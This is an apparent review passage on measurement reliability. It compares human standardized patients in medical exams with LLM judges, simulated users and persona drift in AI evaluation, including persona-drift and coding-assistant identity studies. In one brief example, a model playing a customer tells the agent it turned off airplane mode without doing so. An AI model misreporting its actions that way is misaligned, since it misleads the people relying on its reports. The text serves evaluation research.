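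Some raters were also consistently harsher. The Illinois SPs gave the students an average of 62 percent and the Manitoba SPs 67 percent. With a pass mark of 60 percent, the Illinois SPs would have failed half of the encounters and the Manitoba SPs a third. In one case, the Illinois SP failed 32 of 35 students, while the two Manitoba SPs failed 6 and 10 of the same students. The ordinary correlation between the universities' scores in this case was 0.48, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.21.

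SPs from the same university differed from each other about as often as SPs from different universities. The difference was statistically significant in 6 of 12 pairs from Manitoba and in 11 of 25 pairs with one SP from each university. Much of the disagreement therefore came from individual raters rather than from the universities. If a site has only one SP for a case, that person's severity affects every student there and looks like a difference between sites.

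Overall, differences between raters of the same case accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Two earlier studies by other researchers had put this share at around 2 percent. Tamblyn couldn't determine the reason for the gap but suspected the quality of the raters, their training or the forms. The SPs in this study had been introduced to the form but hadn't practiced using it. In a long exam, a student who meets a dozen SPs will probably get some harsh ones and some lenient ones, so the differences partly cancel out unless the student has to pass each case separately.

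In the thesis, SPs who portrayed the patient more accurately also gave more reliable total scores, with a correlation of 0.66 across 26 SPs. Tamblyn proposes that, if other studies confirm this, schools could test SPs for only one of the two skills. That seems risky, because this correlation leaves more than half of the variation in reliability unexplained, so some good actors will still be poor raters.

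### Training raters and keeping them calibrated

Dickter, Stielstra and Lineberry (2015), in *Interrater Reliability of Standardized Actors Versus Nonactors in a Simulation Based Assessment*, describe much more thorough preparation. Their raters spent eight hours learning a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items, such as whether the student spoke to the patient alone. They first went through each item and the behavior it was supposed to cover. Then they watched short clips together, clear examples first and ambiguous ones later, and discussed how to score them. They also discussed hypothetical cases. Finally, each rater scored six full-length videos alone and compared the results with the group's. Psychologists call this frame-of-reference training because it gives raters a common standard as well as common instructions.

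Six newcomers, mostly from graduate programs outside medicine, took this training. The researchers compared them with six SPs who had the same training and also had experience with the scenario. All twelve scored videos of the same 21 students. The estimated reliability of a single SP's scores was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the scores separated stronger from weaker students without any rater error. For a single newcomer it was 0.40, and reaching 0.70 would require averaging the scores of four newcomers. The newcomers were less consistent with one another than the SPs were, but the two groups gave similar scores on average.

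Together, the SPs had completed more than 150 of these encounters, and they had discussed their ratings afterwards. They may also have cared more about the task. Dickter and colleagues can't say which of these advantages made the difference, and they had only one scenario and six people per group. Still, the result is a reason for caution about training raters once with no follow-up. The researchers also suggest recalculating reliability with each rater left out in turn. If it hardly falls without a particular rater, that rater may need more training.

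A well-trained rater's severity can still change during an exam. In *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, Coetzee and Monteiro (2019) studied five administrations of the same 12-station OSCE and found examiners becoming progressively harsher in only one of 228 scoring opportunities. Candidates who went early seemed to have a slight advantage, enough to change the result of one person who was close to the pass mark on all the other stations. Other studies have found more drift, and Coetzee and Monteiro think examiner training may have limited it here. At least in this exam, drift was a much smaller problem than the steady differences in severity at Manitoba.

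Recalibration is the remedy for both. Shirazi and colleagues held weekly meetings where the SPs reviewed common mistakes in portrayal and scoring and received feedback from faculty and each other. These meetings may partly explain the SPs' high agreement, although the study had no comparison group without them. A school can also keep a few recordings with agreed scores and slip them in among the new ones. Since these recordings stay the same, a shift in a rater's scores for them tells the trainer that the rater has changed.

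### Language models as judges

An LLM judge avoids the SP's dual task, and its earlier verdicts can't influence later ones if the developer starts a fresh conversation for each transcript. But it still has to apply the checklist as an expert would.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 92 medical students in Beijing. Each student had a spoken conversation of up to 15 minutes with a model-played patient who had a fever, diarrhea or a cough. Afterwards, one of ten faculty members and a judge built on DeepSeek-V3 each scored the student out of 100. Half the points were for gathering information, based on about 40 checklist items, and half were for communication. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by looking for systematic errors on 15 old records and then checked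 it on 30 others. The faculty were less well prepared in this respect, since they received a brief orientation and no formal calibration.

The intraclass correlation between the judge and the faculty was 0.51 for the total score, 0.54 for information gathering and only 0.29 for communication. The median scores were nearly the same, at 93 and 94. For individual students, however, the faculty's score could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points below the judge's to 7.5 points above, which is a wide margin given that all the faculty's scores lie between 84 and 99.

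The narrow range of scores also lowers the intraclass correlation. All the students had completed seven weeks of history-taking training, and most did very well, so their scores differed little. Gao and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been about 0.72 with a more varied group, but this is a statistical adjustment that only a test with weaker students could confirm.

Differences among the faculty also lowered the agreement. After the researchers accounted for the judge's score and the case, 37 percent of the remaining variation in the faculty's total scores, and 52 percent in their communication scores, came from some faculty members being stricter than others. Agreement between the judge and individual faculty members ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, always higher than the overall figure. Each of these estimates rests on only eight to ten students, but they fit the idea that the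 judge was partly being compared with ten different standards.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the judge was relatively generous to weaker students, but their figures seem to show that it was harder on them. The faculty gave higher scores than the judge, by a margin that grew as performance got worse, and the judge's lowest score was 77, compared with the faculty's 84. A school that used the written conclusion to adjust its pass mark would move it in the wrong direction.

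Because only one faculty member scored each student, the study can't show how well two of them would have agreed. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, collected this information. Their benchmark tests models that explain to a simulated patient what to do after leaving the hospital. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scores the conversations, and physicians scored a sample of the same material without seeing the judge's answers. The researchers treat the agreement between physicians as the ceiling for the judge:

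| What was judged | Statistic | Two physicians | Judge and physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the conversation covered a topic | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whether the patient's answers afterwards were right | Weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Whether the hospital's note supports a claim | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Whether a claim is sound medical advice | Weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.41 |
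| Quality of the conversation | Rank correlation | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The judge came fairly close to the physicians on factual questions, such as whether the conversation had covered a topic. It was further behind on whether the advice was medically sound. As at Manitoba and in Beijing, overall quality was the hardest to agree on.

The judge's apparent advantage over the physicians in the last row is probably noise. The two physicians had only 20 of these conversations in common, and the uncertainty range around their correlation includes zero. They also used the scale differently. One gave the top mark for clarity to 42 of 45 conversations, while the other tended to score about a point lower. On another statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, the physicians reached 0.87 and the judge 0.82. So the raters agreed that most conversations were good but not on which were better, and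 a benchmark needs agreement on which are better to rank models.

"Ceiling" is also a slightly misleading word, because a judge could agree with physicians more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose two physicians' scores each consist of the truth plus random error, and the scores correlate at 0.49. A judge that made no errors would correlate with each physician at 0.70 (the square root of 0.49). A judge that only matches the physicians' agreement is therefore roughly as good as one more physician.

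The safety results need the most care. The physicians reviewed 35 claims that the judge had flagged as harmful and confirmed 17. They also reviewed 30 claims that it had rated appropriate and found 4 harmful. These counts don't support Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the judge raises false alarms more often than it misses harm, and that the benchmark's rates of unsafe advice are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The judge approves far more claims than it flags, and even for the worst model it flagged only about 1 percent as unsafe. Out of 1,000 claims, it might flag 10, of which about 5 would be false alarms. If just 1 percent of the other 990 were harmful, it would miss about 10. In the physicians' sample, 13 percent of the approved claims were harmful, although 30 claims are too few for a reliable estimate.

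### When raters agree and are wrong

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different raters get similar results, but not validity, which is whether those results measure what they are supposed to. For example, two SPs who learned the checklist from the same trainer may both give credit for "Is everyone at home well?" as a question about family history, and both be wrong because the physician who wrote the case wanted a more specific question.

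Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, trained LLM judges on 2,302 messages that medical students had written to model-played patients. Seven people had labeled each message on four criteria, and the researchers kept the most common label for each. The best LLM judge matched that label 82 to 84 percent of the time. As with the 200 items above, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the most frequent label is across the messages. If nearly all the messages were professional, a judge that called every one professional would look accurate. Zheng and colleagues report that their judge did better than one that always gave the same label, and the margin is more informative than the accuracy.

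One of the four criteria was whether the message fitted the conversation so far, but the model's input was only the student's message. A judge can learn which messages people usually label as distracting, and it may match their labels quite well. But without the conversation, it can't determine whether "Does the pain spread anywhere?" is a sensible next question or one that the patient answered a minute ago.

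Adding judges is a common response to doubts about a single one. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make mistakes on the same items, the vote will be no more accurate than a single judge. But the judges on this second panel would always agree, so the panel would look better to someone who measured only agreement.

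Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. Suppose the chest-pain patient says in the opening line that the pain spreads to the left arm. The blueprint forbids this, but three different judges might all let it pass because it is what a heart patient in a textbook would say. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash alongside their own judge. On conversation quality, all three correlated weakly with the physicians, at between 0.28 and 0.29, so the researchers kept the single judge. This was a reasonable way to save money, but the similar correlations don't prove that the models make the same mistakes. When the physicians themselves barely agree, even an excellent judge would have trouble reaching a much higher correlation.

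A judge may also favor text from its own model or a close relative, a bias called self-preference. In *DischargeBench*, the judge and two of the models it scored belong to Google's Gemma family. The larger of the two, MedGemma-27b, was the best open model on conversation quality, close behind OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but it scored below both Qwen3 models on topics covered and on the patient's understanding. MedGemma may converse well but omit information, so these scores aren't evidence of favoritism. A developer could test for favoritism by having judges from several families score the same conversations and checking whether each one ranks its relatives higher than the human raters do.

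Repeating the judgment is less informative with a model than with a person. When SPs scored the same students twice, their low agreement with themselves showed that their scoring was unreliable. Both Gao and colleagues and Jang and colleagues turned off the randomness in their judges, so a second run is likely to give the same answer whether or not it is correct. The developer can learn more by making small changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions or reordering the checklist items, and seeing which verdicts change. A judge that passes this test may still have a stable bias, and averaging over thousands of conversations won't remove it.

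To find errors that all the judges share, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from a judge. *UserProxyBench* used a log of what the simulated customers had done, which revealed skipped actions that the judge had missed. A conversation with a patient leaves no such log, but the developer can create known errors, for example by taking a transcript in which the patient followed every rule and changing one line so that he brings up his father's heart attack without being asked. The judge should flag the changed version and accept the original. With a few dozen such pairs, covering both subtle and obvious mistakes, the developer can count the errors a judge misses and those it flags by mistake.

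## One role played by several performers

When several SPs play one case, more rehearsal doesn't necessarily make their performances alike. Each SP can learn to play it the same way every time and still play it differently from the others.

### Four SPs for each case in Alberta

*Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) looked for such differences in an exam that helped decide which foreign-trained doctors got residency positions in Alberta, Canada. The organizers ran four parallel tracks to get 142 candidates through ten stations, and each track had its own SP for every case. All the SPs had worked in a high-stakes exam before.

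The researchers filmed four stations: a man with chest pain from acid reflux, a young woman with an ectopic pregnancy (the emergency case), a daughter worried about her father's memory, and a teenager asking for contraceptive pills. One trainer had prepared all sixteen SPs. They took six encounters from each SP's day: the first, middle and last of the morning and of the afternoon. They also filmed two SPs who played the emergency case at another location, where a different trainer had prepared them.

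Two physicians marked each item on a checklist as "yes," "yes, but" or "not done," and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 85 percent of the ratings, and kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 85 percent agreement on three possible answers gives a kappa of about 0.78 at most, but agreement was good by either measure.

The SPs for a case mostly sounded alike but differed more in what they showed with their faces and bodies. The woman in the emergency case was supposed to have a swollen abdomen. One SP showed this in all six encounters, two never did, and the fourth partly showed it in one. In the memory case, the raters found three SPs' facial expressions appropriate in at least five of six encounters and the fourth SP's in none. In three or four encounters, two of the SPs playing the teenager conveyed some worry about their mother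 finding out about a boyfriend, while the other two never did.

Most of these SPs' portrayals didn't change noticeably over the day. In the terms Yauger and colleagues report, reproducibility was fairly good and replicability was poor. By watching only one SP per case, even for the whole day, the trainer would have missed most of the differences between SPs.

### When "yes" is the wrong answer

The study's accuracy totals are less trustworthy than its individual ratings. Seven of the ten items on the emergency checklist describe things the SP should do, such as screaming when the examiner releases pressure on the abdomen. The other three describe mistakes: volunteering information about the main complaint, volunteering gynecological history, and reacting to an irrelevant part of the physical examination. A "yes" on any of these three means the SP made a mistake, but the published totals add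 up every "yes" on the checklist.

The SP in track 3 volunteered both kinds of information in all six encounters. These twelve unrequested disclosures count as twelve accurate features and help to make this SP the most accurate of the four. Reversing the three items gives a different order:

| SP at the main location | Published accuracy | Features shown (of 42) | Mistakes avoided (of 18) | Accuracy after reversal |
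|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 42% | 24 | 17 | 68% |
| Track 2 | 57% | 29 | 13 | 70% |
| Track 3 | 63% | 26 | 5 | 52% |
| Track 4 | 33% | 17 | 12 | 48% |

The last three columns are recalculated from the published counts and don't appear in the study. They treat a "yes, but" on a mistake as a mistake. Ignoring the single "yes, but" in track 3 would raise that SP to 53 percent, still well below track 1.

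The exact percentages are provisional because the cameras sometimes missed an SP's face or body, and an encounter the raters couldn't judge should count as missing rather than wrong. But the raters did observe twelve disclosures in track 3 and only one in track 1.

Track 3 is slightly ahead of track 1 on the seven features alone, so the reversal comes entirely from the disclosures. One SP has to learn to wait for the question and the other to show a swollen abdomen, but the trainer could not see this from a single accuracy score.

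The effect is even larger in the memory case, where five of the nine items describe mistakes. An SP who did everything right would have earned 24 "yes" ratings, which the paper's method would have scored as 50 percent accuracy. The published figures are 40 to 58 percent, and Baig and colleagues call this the least accurate case. After the same reversal, the four SPs score between 87 and 96 percent.

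The paper also contains arithmetic errors. Both totals for the other location are six lower than the sum of their rows, and three of the four "yes" totals for the chest-pain case don't match their rows. So the paper's comparison with the much higher accuracy at Manitoba isn't meaningful.

The scoring may also explain the low values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the scores on a checklist's items rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.74 for the chest-pain case and 0.56 for the teenager, but only 0.40 for the emergency and 0.41 for the memory case. Baig and colleagues attribute the two lowest values to poor camera angles. Those two cases also have the most items describing mistakes, which would lower alpha if nobody reversed their scores before the calculation. Even with correct scoring, a good checklist can have a low alpha, because an SP can be good at showing pain but poor at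 withholding information until asked.

The same thing happens with models. Jain and Sandhu ranked seven models playing customers by how often each followed all its instructions. When they left out the rules about disclosure, one model rose from sixth place to third and another fell from fourth to last. Across the seven models, scores on the disclosure rules barely correlated with scores on the other instructions (0.07). If a developer combines the two into one score, the ranking therefore depends mostly on how much weight disclosure gets.

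### What counts as another performer for a model

A school can simply count its SPs. With a language model it's less obvious what another performer would be.

Running the same model again with the same prompt is like having the same SP see the next student. The model's wording will vary, but its habits will stay the same. If it tends to mention the pain in the left arm in its opening line, it will tend to do so across a hundred conversations, and the hundredth will add little to what the developer learned from the first twenty.

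Paraphrasing the prompt is more like having another trainer teach the case. The same model may apply "mention smoking only if asked about habits" differently from "don't bring up smoking yourself." A developer who has tried only one wording can't tell whether a fault comes from the model or the wording.

A different model is a different performer, and so is a new version of the same model, even if the name stays the same. Even closely related models can perform differently. In the telecom tasks of Jain and Sandhu's benchmark, one Gemma model followed all its instructions in 78 percent of conversations, and a slightly smaller Gemma did so in 59 percent. A newer model can also do worse than an older one: across all four kinds of task, GPT-5.4-mini followed its instructions in 60 percent of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 75 percent. The newer model was also set to reason at length before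 replying, which the older one can't do, so a description of the performer should include the settings as well as the model's name.

How much a developer needs to test depends on what the developer claims. If a school will use one model with one prompt all year, repeated conversations with that combination are enough. If the developer claims that a case blueprint works with any good model, the tests have to cover several models and several prompt wordings.

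### Separating performers from repeats

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to plan such tests. An ordinary reliability coefficient combines all sources of error into one figure. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, then predicts how reliable the results would be with more performers, more repeats or both.

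Suppose a developer has many patient roles and wants to know which are hardest to play. Different performers play each role, and every conversation gets a portrayal accuracy score from 0 to 100. The scores vary for three reasons, with these invented variances:

- Some roles really are harder than others (40).
- Some performers are better than others at the same role (10).
- The same performer does better in some conversations than in others (50).

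The developer is interested only in the differences between roles. The other two sources are error, and averaging reduces them at different rates:

reliability = role variance / (role variance + performer variance / number of performers + repeat variance / number of conversations)

Here the number of conversations is the total for each role. With ten conversations from one performer, reliability is 40 / (40 + 10 + 5), or 0.73. If five performers have two conversations each, the total is still ten, but reliability rises to 40 / (40 + 2 + 5), or 0.85.

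| Performers per role | Conversations per performer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 |

Ten conversations spread over five performers are more informative than a thousand with one. Repeats average out a performer's good and bad runs, but they don't change how good that performer is, so reliability with one performer can never exceed 40 / 50, or 0.80. This matters more for models than for people, because rerunning a model is so easy that it's tempting to collect thousands of repeats and call the result precise.

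The most spread-out design in the table has only one conversation per performer, so the developer can't tell a weak performer from an unlucky conversation. Separating the two requires at least two performers per role and two conversations per performer. In the example, the average of two conversations has a repeat variance of 25. If the performers' averages within a role have a variance of 35, the remaining 10 is the variance between performers. A small trial can provide these estimates before the developer runs a large one, although they will be rough with only two or three performers.

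If the same five performers play every role, a performer who is weak at everything lowers every role's score equally and doesn't affect how the roles rank. The ranking is affected only if performers are good at some roles and bad at others. But if the developer wants each role to reach a fixed standard, such as 90 percent accuracy, a performer's general weakness matters too.

The formula also assumes that the performers are a fair sample of those the developer cares about. Five models from one company may share habits that a sixth from elsewhere doesn't have. In that case, the variance among the five will be too small, and the result will look better than it should.

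### Whether students' scores change

The same calculation can be applied to students instead of roles, treating the SPs as a source of error in the students' marks. Baig and colleagues couldn't do this analysis because they didn't get approval to use the candidates' scores. They still suggest that the portrayals probably didn't affect those scores, since each SP was stable over the day. But candidates in different tracks met different SPs, so a candidate whose SP presented a flat abdomen could still be at a disadvantage, even if that SP presented it the same way all day. The paper's abstract is more cautious and warns that such differences may add substantial error.

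Tamblyn compared SPs' accuracy with students' scores in 632 encounters. Less accurate SPs were associated with higher student scores for data collection (history and physical examination), case management and interpersonal skills, though one might expect lower scores. Accuracy was not significantly related to scores for diagnosis or overall competence. The thesis's abstract mentions only an inverse relationship with "competence score," which makes the result sound more general than it was.

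One possible reason is that careless performers are also generous raters. The relationship was inverse in 18 of 28 cases for data collection and 13 of 18 for interpersonal skills, both of which the SPs scored themselves. It was inverse in fewer than half the cases for diagnosis and management, which they didn't score. Tamblyn also compared the scores that accurate and inaccurate SPs gave to videotapes of the same students. The inaccurate SPs tended to give higher scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

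Generosity can't explain the result for management, though. Tamblyn's other suggestion is that poorly trained SPs give students extra help, for example by hinting at the diagnosis or at what to examine next. This could raise the scores for data collection and management but probably not for interpersonal skills. The study couldn't test this explanation, because the accuracy checklist covered only the features in the case. An SP who presented them all correctly but also gave hints could still score 100 percent.

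The evidence for individual cases is weak. After correction for the number of tests, only one relationship in one case was significant, and most cases had too few encounters to detect a moderate effect. For management, the combined relationship was inverse even though only 10 of 24 cases showed an inverse relationship, so a few cases may have produced the result. Tamblyn also checked whether SPs who volunteered more information gave their students more similar scores, as they might if they were helping weaker students. For data collection, the results fit this pattern in 15 of 26 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

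The percentage of correct features is also a crude measure of what matters to a student. In one case, the two SPs averaged 98 and 100 percent accuracy, yet errors in a single feature seem to have affected how students diagnosed and managed the patient. Tamblyn recommends weighting each feature by its importance for those decisions and having someone other than the SP score the student. Using a separate scorer would remove generous scoring as an explanation, and recording everything the SP adds to the case would help test the other explanation.

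Even two flawless portrayals can produce different scores. In *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, 105 students saw the same case played by either a man or a woman. They asked the man about alcohol in 74.0 percent of encounters and the woman in 54.6 percent. Male students also seemed less likely to ask the woman about work (30 versus 59 percent), but this result was borderline significant. The researchers compared many questions, so one or two differences of this size could be due to chance. If the alcohol difference is real, it comes from the students, so more rehearsal for the SPs wouldn't remove it. Students who happened to see the man would still have an advantage on an exam that gives a point for asking about alcohol.

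### Simulated users as a source of measurement error

In tests of AI agents, the agent takes the student's place and a simulated user takes the SP's. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes this user as part of the measuring apparatus, since it generates its side of each conversation from scratch. The paper also cites recent studies in which changing the user's persona, dialect or demographic details changed an agent's results, though the agent stayed the same. This resembles the difference between the male and female SPs.

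The 15-point range in *UserProxyBench* is an average over four kinds of task, and the choice of performer affected some much more than others. The same agent's average score ranged from 0.588 to 0.886 on retail tasks, depending on who played the customer, but only from 0.412 to 0.458 on banking tasks. The banking range may be narrower because those tasks were so hard that the agent failed most of them with any customer.

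The effect also depends on the type of mistake. Customers abandoned their goal or accepted something they should have refused in only 134 conversations, but the agent's success rate in such conversations was about 52 percentage points lower. When customers gave information too early, the average drop was only 4 points. On the telecom tasks, the agent had the same score, 0.947, with two simulated customers, although one had followed all its instructions in 74 percent of conversations and the other in 47 percent.

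Like the SPs with the flat abdomens, some simulated customers said the right words, but the physical facts were wrong. One told the agent it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but didn't do it. The agent still passed that task.

Jain and Sandhu recommend choosing the cheapest simulated user that follows its instructions often enough. This is sensible for screening out bad performers, but it leaves the developer with only one, and performers that follow instructions about equally often can still give different results. Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5 percent of conversations and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 86.4 percent, yet the agent scored 0.763 on retail tasks with Gemma-31B as the customer and 0.886 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Each customer went through each task only once, so part of this gap is luck. Separating luck from the effect of a particular customer making a particular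 task easier requires repeats as well as several performers.

These results show that two agents shouldn't be compared if each was tested with a different simulated user. Even when all agents are tested with the same user, the choice of user might change their ranking, but only if some agents benefit more than others from an easier one. This could happen if one agent asks good questions and another relies on customers who volunteer everything. If an easier customer raises every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. *UserProxyBench* tested only one agent, so it can't measure whether rankings change. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that results depend on which model plays the user, but it also tested only one agent, GPT-4o, and acknowledges that the effects may differ for weaker or stronger agents.

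To find out, a developer would have several agents work with several simulated users on the same tasks, and repeat at least some of the conversations. Three agents, four users and 100 tasks, with each conversation run twice, would make 2,400 conversations. Simulating the user's side of a conversation cost between 0.6 and 18 cents in *UserProxyBench*, so for most developers the agents would be the larger expense.

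Adding simulated users won't correct a fault they all share, just as adding judges to a panel won't. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike than the people. They were also more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. If such habits raise an agent's success rate by 5 points with every simulated user, the average over all 31 will also be 5 points too high.

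## Losing the role within one conversation

A performer can start a conversation as the right patient and finish it as someone else. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend, played by another model, about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges read just those turns and rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without reminders of the role, the average score fell from 27.5 at the start to 7.6 at the end, even though each conversation had only 28 turns, half of them the friend's.

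Changes in topic may explain part of this decline. A student has more chances to seem distracted when describing a lesson than when saying goodbye. *Stable Personas* (2026), which used 18-turn conversations, acknowledges that wandering topics may have given its models fewer opportunities to show the role. But in the experiment by Leins and colleagues, scores fell less when the model received reminders, so it could have shown more of the symptoms than it did without them.

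### How a 1 percent error rate adds up

Suppose a model playing the chest-pain patient stays in role in 99 percent of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it stays in role for a whole interview of 50 replies is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

A model that seems almost perfect when judged one reply at a time would get through only 60 percent of these interviews without a slip. If each interview had 100 replies, it would get through 37 percent.

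Independence means that earlier replies make no difference to the next one, as with rolls of a die. In a conversation, however, the model reads everything it has written before it replies. If it drifts, the chance of a slip may rise over time. If this chance were 0.1 percent for the first reply and climbed steadily to 3 percent for the fiftieth, a developer who tested only the first ten replies would predict that 83 percent of fifty-reply interviews contain no slip. The real figure would be 46 percent.

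Slips can also come in clusters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into the history of models working through long tasks. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. If roles work the same way, a model that slips once is more likely to slip again.

In an extreme case, the model has a 0.04 percent chance of leaving the role at each reply and never returns to it. Over 50 replies, about 1 percent of all replies are out of role, the same as in the first example. But 98 percent of interviews contain no slip, and in the other 2 percent the patient is out of role for about half of the replies on average. For a school, a few ruined interviews are a very different problem from an odd remark in 40 percent of them. The average error rate doesn't show this difference, so a developer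 should also report how many conversations contain a slip, when the first one occurs and whether the model recovers.

### Why a model leaves its role

A model may lose its role because the role description becomes a small part of what it reads. A 300-word description is nearly all of the text at the start, but only a tenth of it after 2,700 words of conversation. When a model chooses its next word, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed that models drift because the weight on the role description decays. It found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between two copies of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model.

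The researchers tested this explanation by increasing the model's attention to the description. Their method raises the description's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1, then shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. If the description has 4 percent of the attention and the power is 0.5, its share becomes 20 percent (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2). This reduced drift, which supports the idea that fading attention contributes to it. The result doesn't rule out other causes, because extra attention to the role might also counteract those.

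Another explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. If the patient has already said "myocardial" twice, a third medical term is a natural continuation. The experiment with inserted errors supports this, and so does *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), in which researchers placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and measured how this shifted the model's answer to a different question. The model was not asked to agree with itself. Both experiments tested the explanation directly, but on task errors and short answers, so it is plausible but less well tested for roles.

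The other speaker can also pull the model out of its role. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They first had each model debate a copy of itself. These debates ended in a style that depended more on the model than on the topic. Ko and Geiping call these endings attractor states because conversations settle into them from different starting points.

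They then paired different models. On their scale, a model scores 0 if it ends where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 if it ends where its partner would have. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, at 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout.

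These figures probably overstate the pull somewhat. A model's last reply varies from run to run, and the calculation starts from such a reply, so random variation tends to look like movement toward the partner. A model with more variable endings would therefore seem easier to pull. Every model also moved further in directions unrelated to its partner's usual ending than toward the partner. The transfer of Haiku's habit is better evidence of influence because the researchers measured it separately.

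Sometimes a model loses its role because of a software mistake. Chat models receive a conversation with labels that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, both may get a transcript whose labels are right for only one of them. The model playing a client then receives the adviser's messages labeled as its own and continues as an adviser. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) gives the example of a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning. After one reply from the adviser, the client asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and ten turns later it is offering emotional support.

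Luo and Laban call this echoing. They tested nine pairings of three models and had people check the conversations. With the usual labels, a model took on its partner's role in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pairing. They then relabeled each transcript so that the model reading it always saw its own lines marked as its own. The human raters found no echoing in these conversations, although an LLM judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent of them. A developer whose simulated patient starts giving medical advice should therefore check the labels before assuming the model is at fault.

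Luo and Laban suggest two further causes that they didn't test separately. One is the tendency to fall back on the assistant character. The other is that each model may treat its partner's slip as the new norm and reply the same way.

### Testing a copy of the conversation

To find out when a model loses its role, a developer can question it in the middle of a conversation without disturbing that conversation. Suppose the student and the chest-pain patient have reached turn 20:

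1. Save a copy of everything the model has in front of it at turn 20, including the role description.
2. Add a probe to the copy, such as "How bad is the pain right now?"
3. Score the answer against the blueprint and delete the copy.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each probe, so that one question can't influence the answer to the next.
5. Let the original conversation continue from turn 20, then do the same at turn 40.

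An evaluator can question a model in a copy of the conversation and leave the original unchanged, but a trainer can't do this with a standardized patient (SP). The trainer could stop the encounter to ask what the patient's father died of, but the question would break the scene and remind the SP of a detail they might otherwise have forgotten. Trainers can only watch and score whatever comes up. Questioning a model in its original conversation would cause the same problem, because the question and answer would stay in the text that the model reads from then on.

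Luo and Laban ask three probe questions: what values guide the client's decisions, how the client copes with stress, and what motivates the client at this stage of life. They compare the answers with those from before the conversation. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow, and texts with similar meanings usually get arrows that point in similar directions. Drift is then:

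drift at turn t = 1 − cosine of the angle between the answer at the start and the answer at turn t

Drift is 0 when the two arrows point the same way, because their cosine is then 1. It rises to 1 when they are at right angles and to its maximum of 2 when they point in opposite directions.

This measure needs no judge, but it misses a lot. Relabeling the transcripts eliminated echoing, yet it lowered the drift scores by only 0.006 to 0.042, and one of the nine reductions could easily be due to chance. The measure can also give too much weight to wording and too little to facts. "My father died of a heart attack" and "My father died in a car crash" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings, although the difference could change a diagnosis. Because the measure compares later answers with the model's own first answer, it captures only the consistency of the portrayal, not its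 accuracy.

A probe also shows only what the model does when asked. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models kept answering direct questions in role while their spontaneous behavior faded. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between having a character represented in the conversation and speaking as that character. A patient who correctly answers the probe about his father at turn 20 may still bring him up unprompted at turn 21. To test for unrequested disclosure, the developer could add a neutral remark to the copy, such as "I see, go on," and check what the patient volunteers.

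### Coding assistants that acquire a favorite language

The largest test of this kind concerns the assistant character. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions, most of them programming work, collected from 29 users of the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. Some sessions ran to more than 2,000 user turns. At various points, the researchers copied the session and asked one of 25 probe questions, such as "Who are you?", "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?"

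An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. A model that said it had no personal preferences got a 3, and one that just picked Python got a 0. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns as the real session. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session moved the model away from the usual assistant character.

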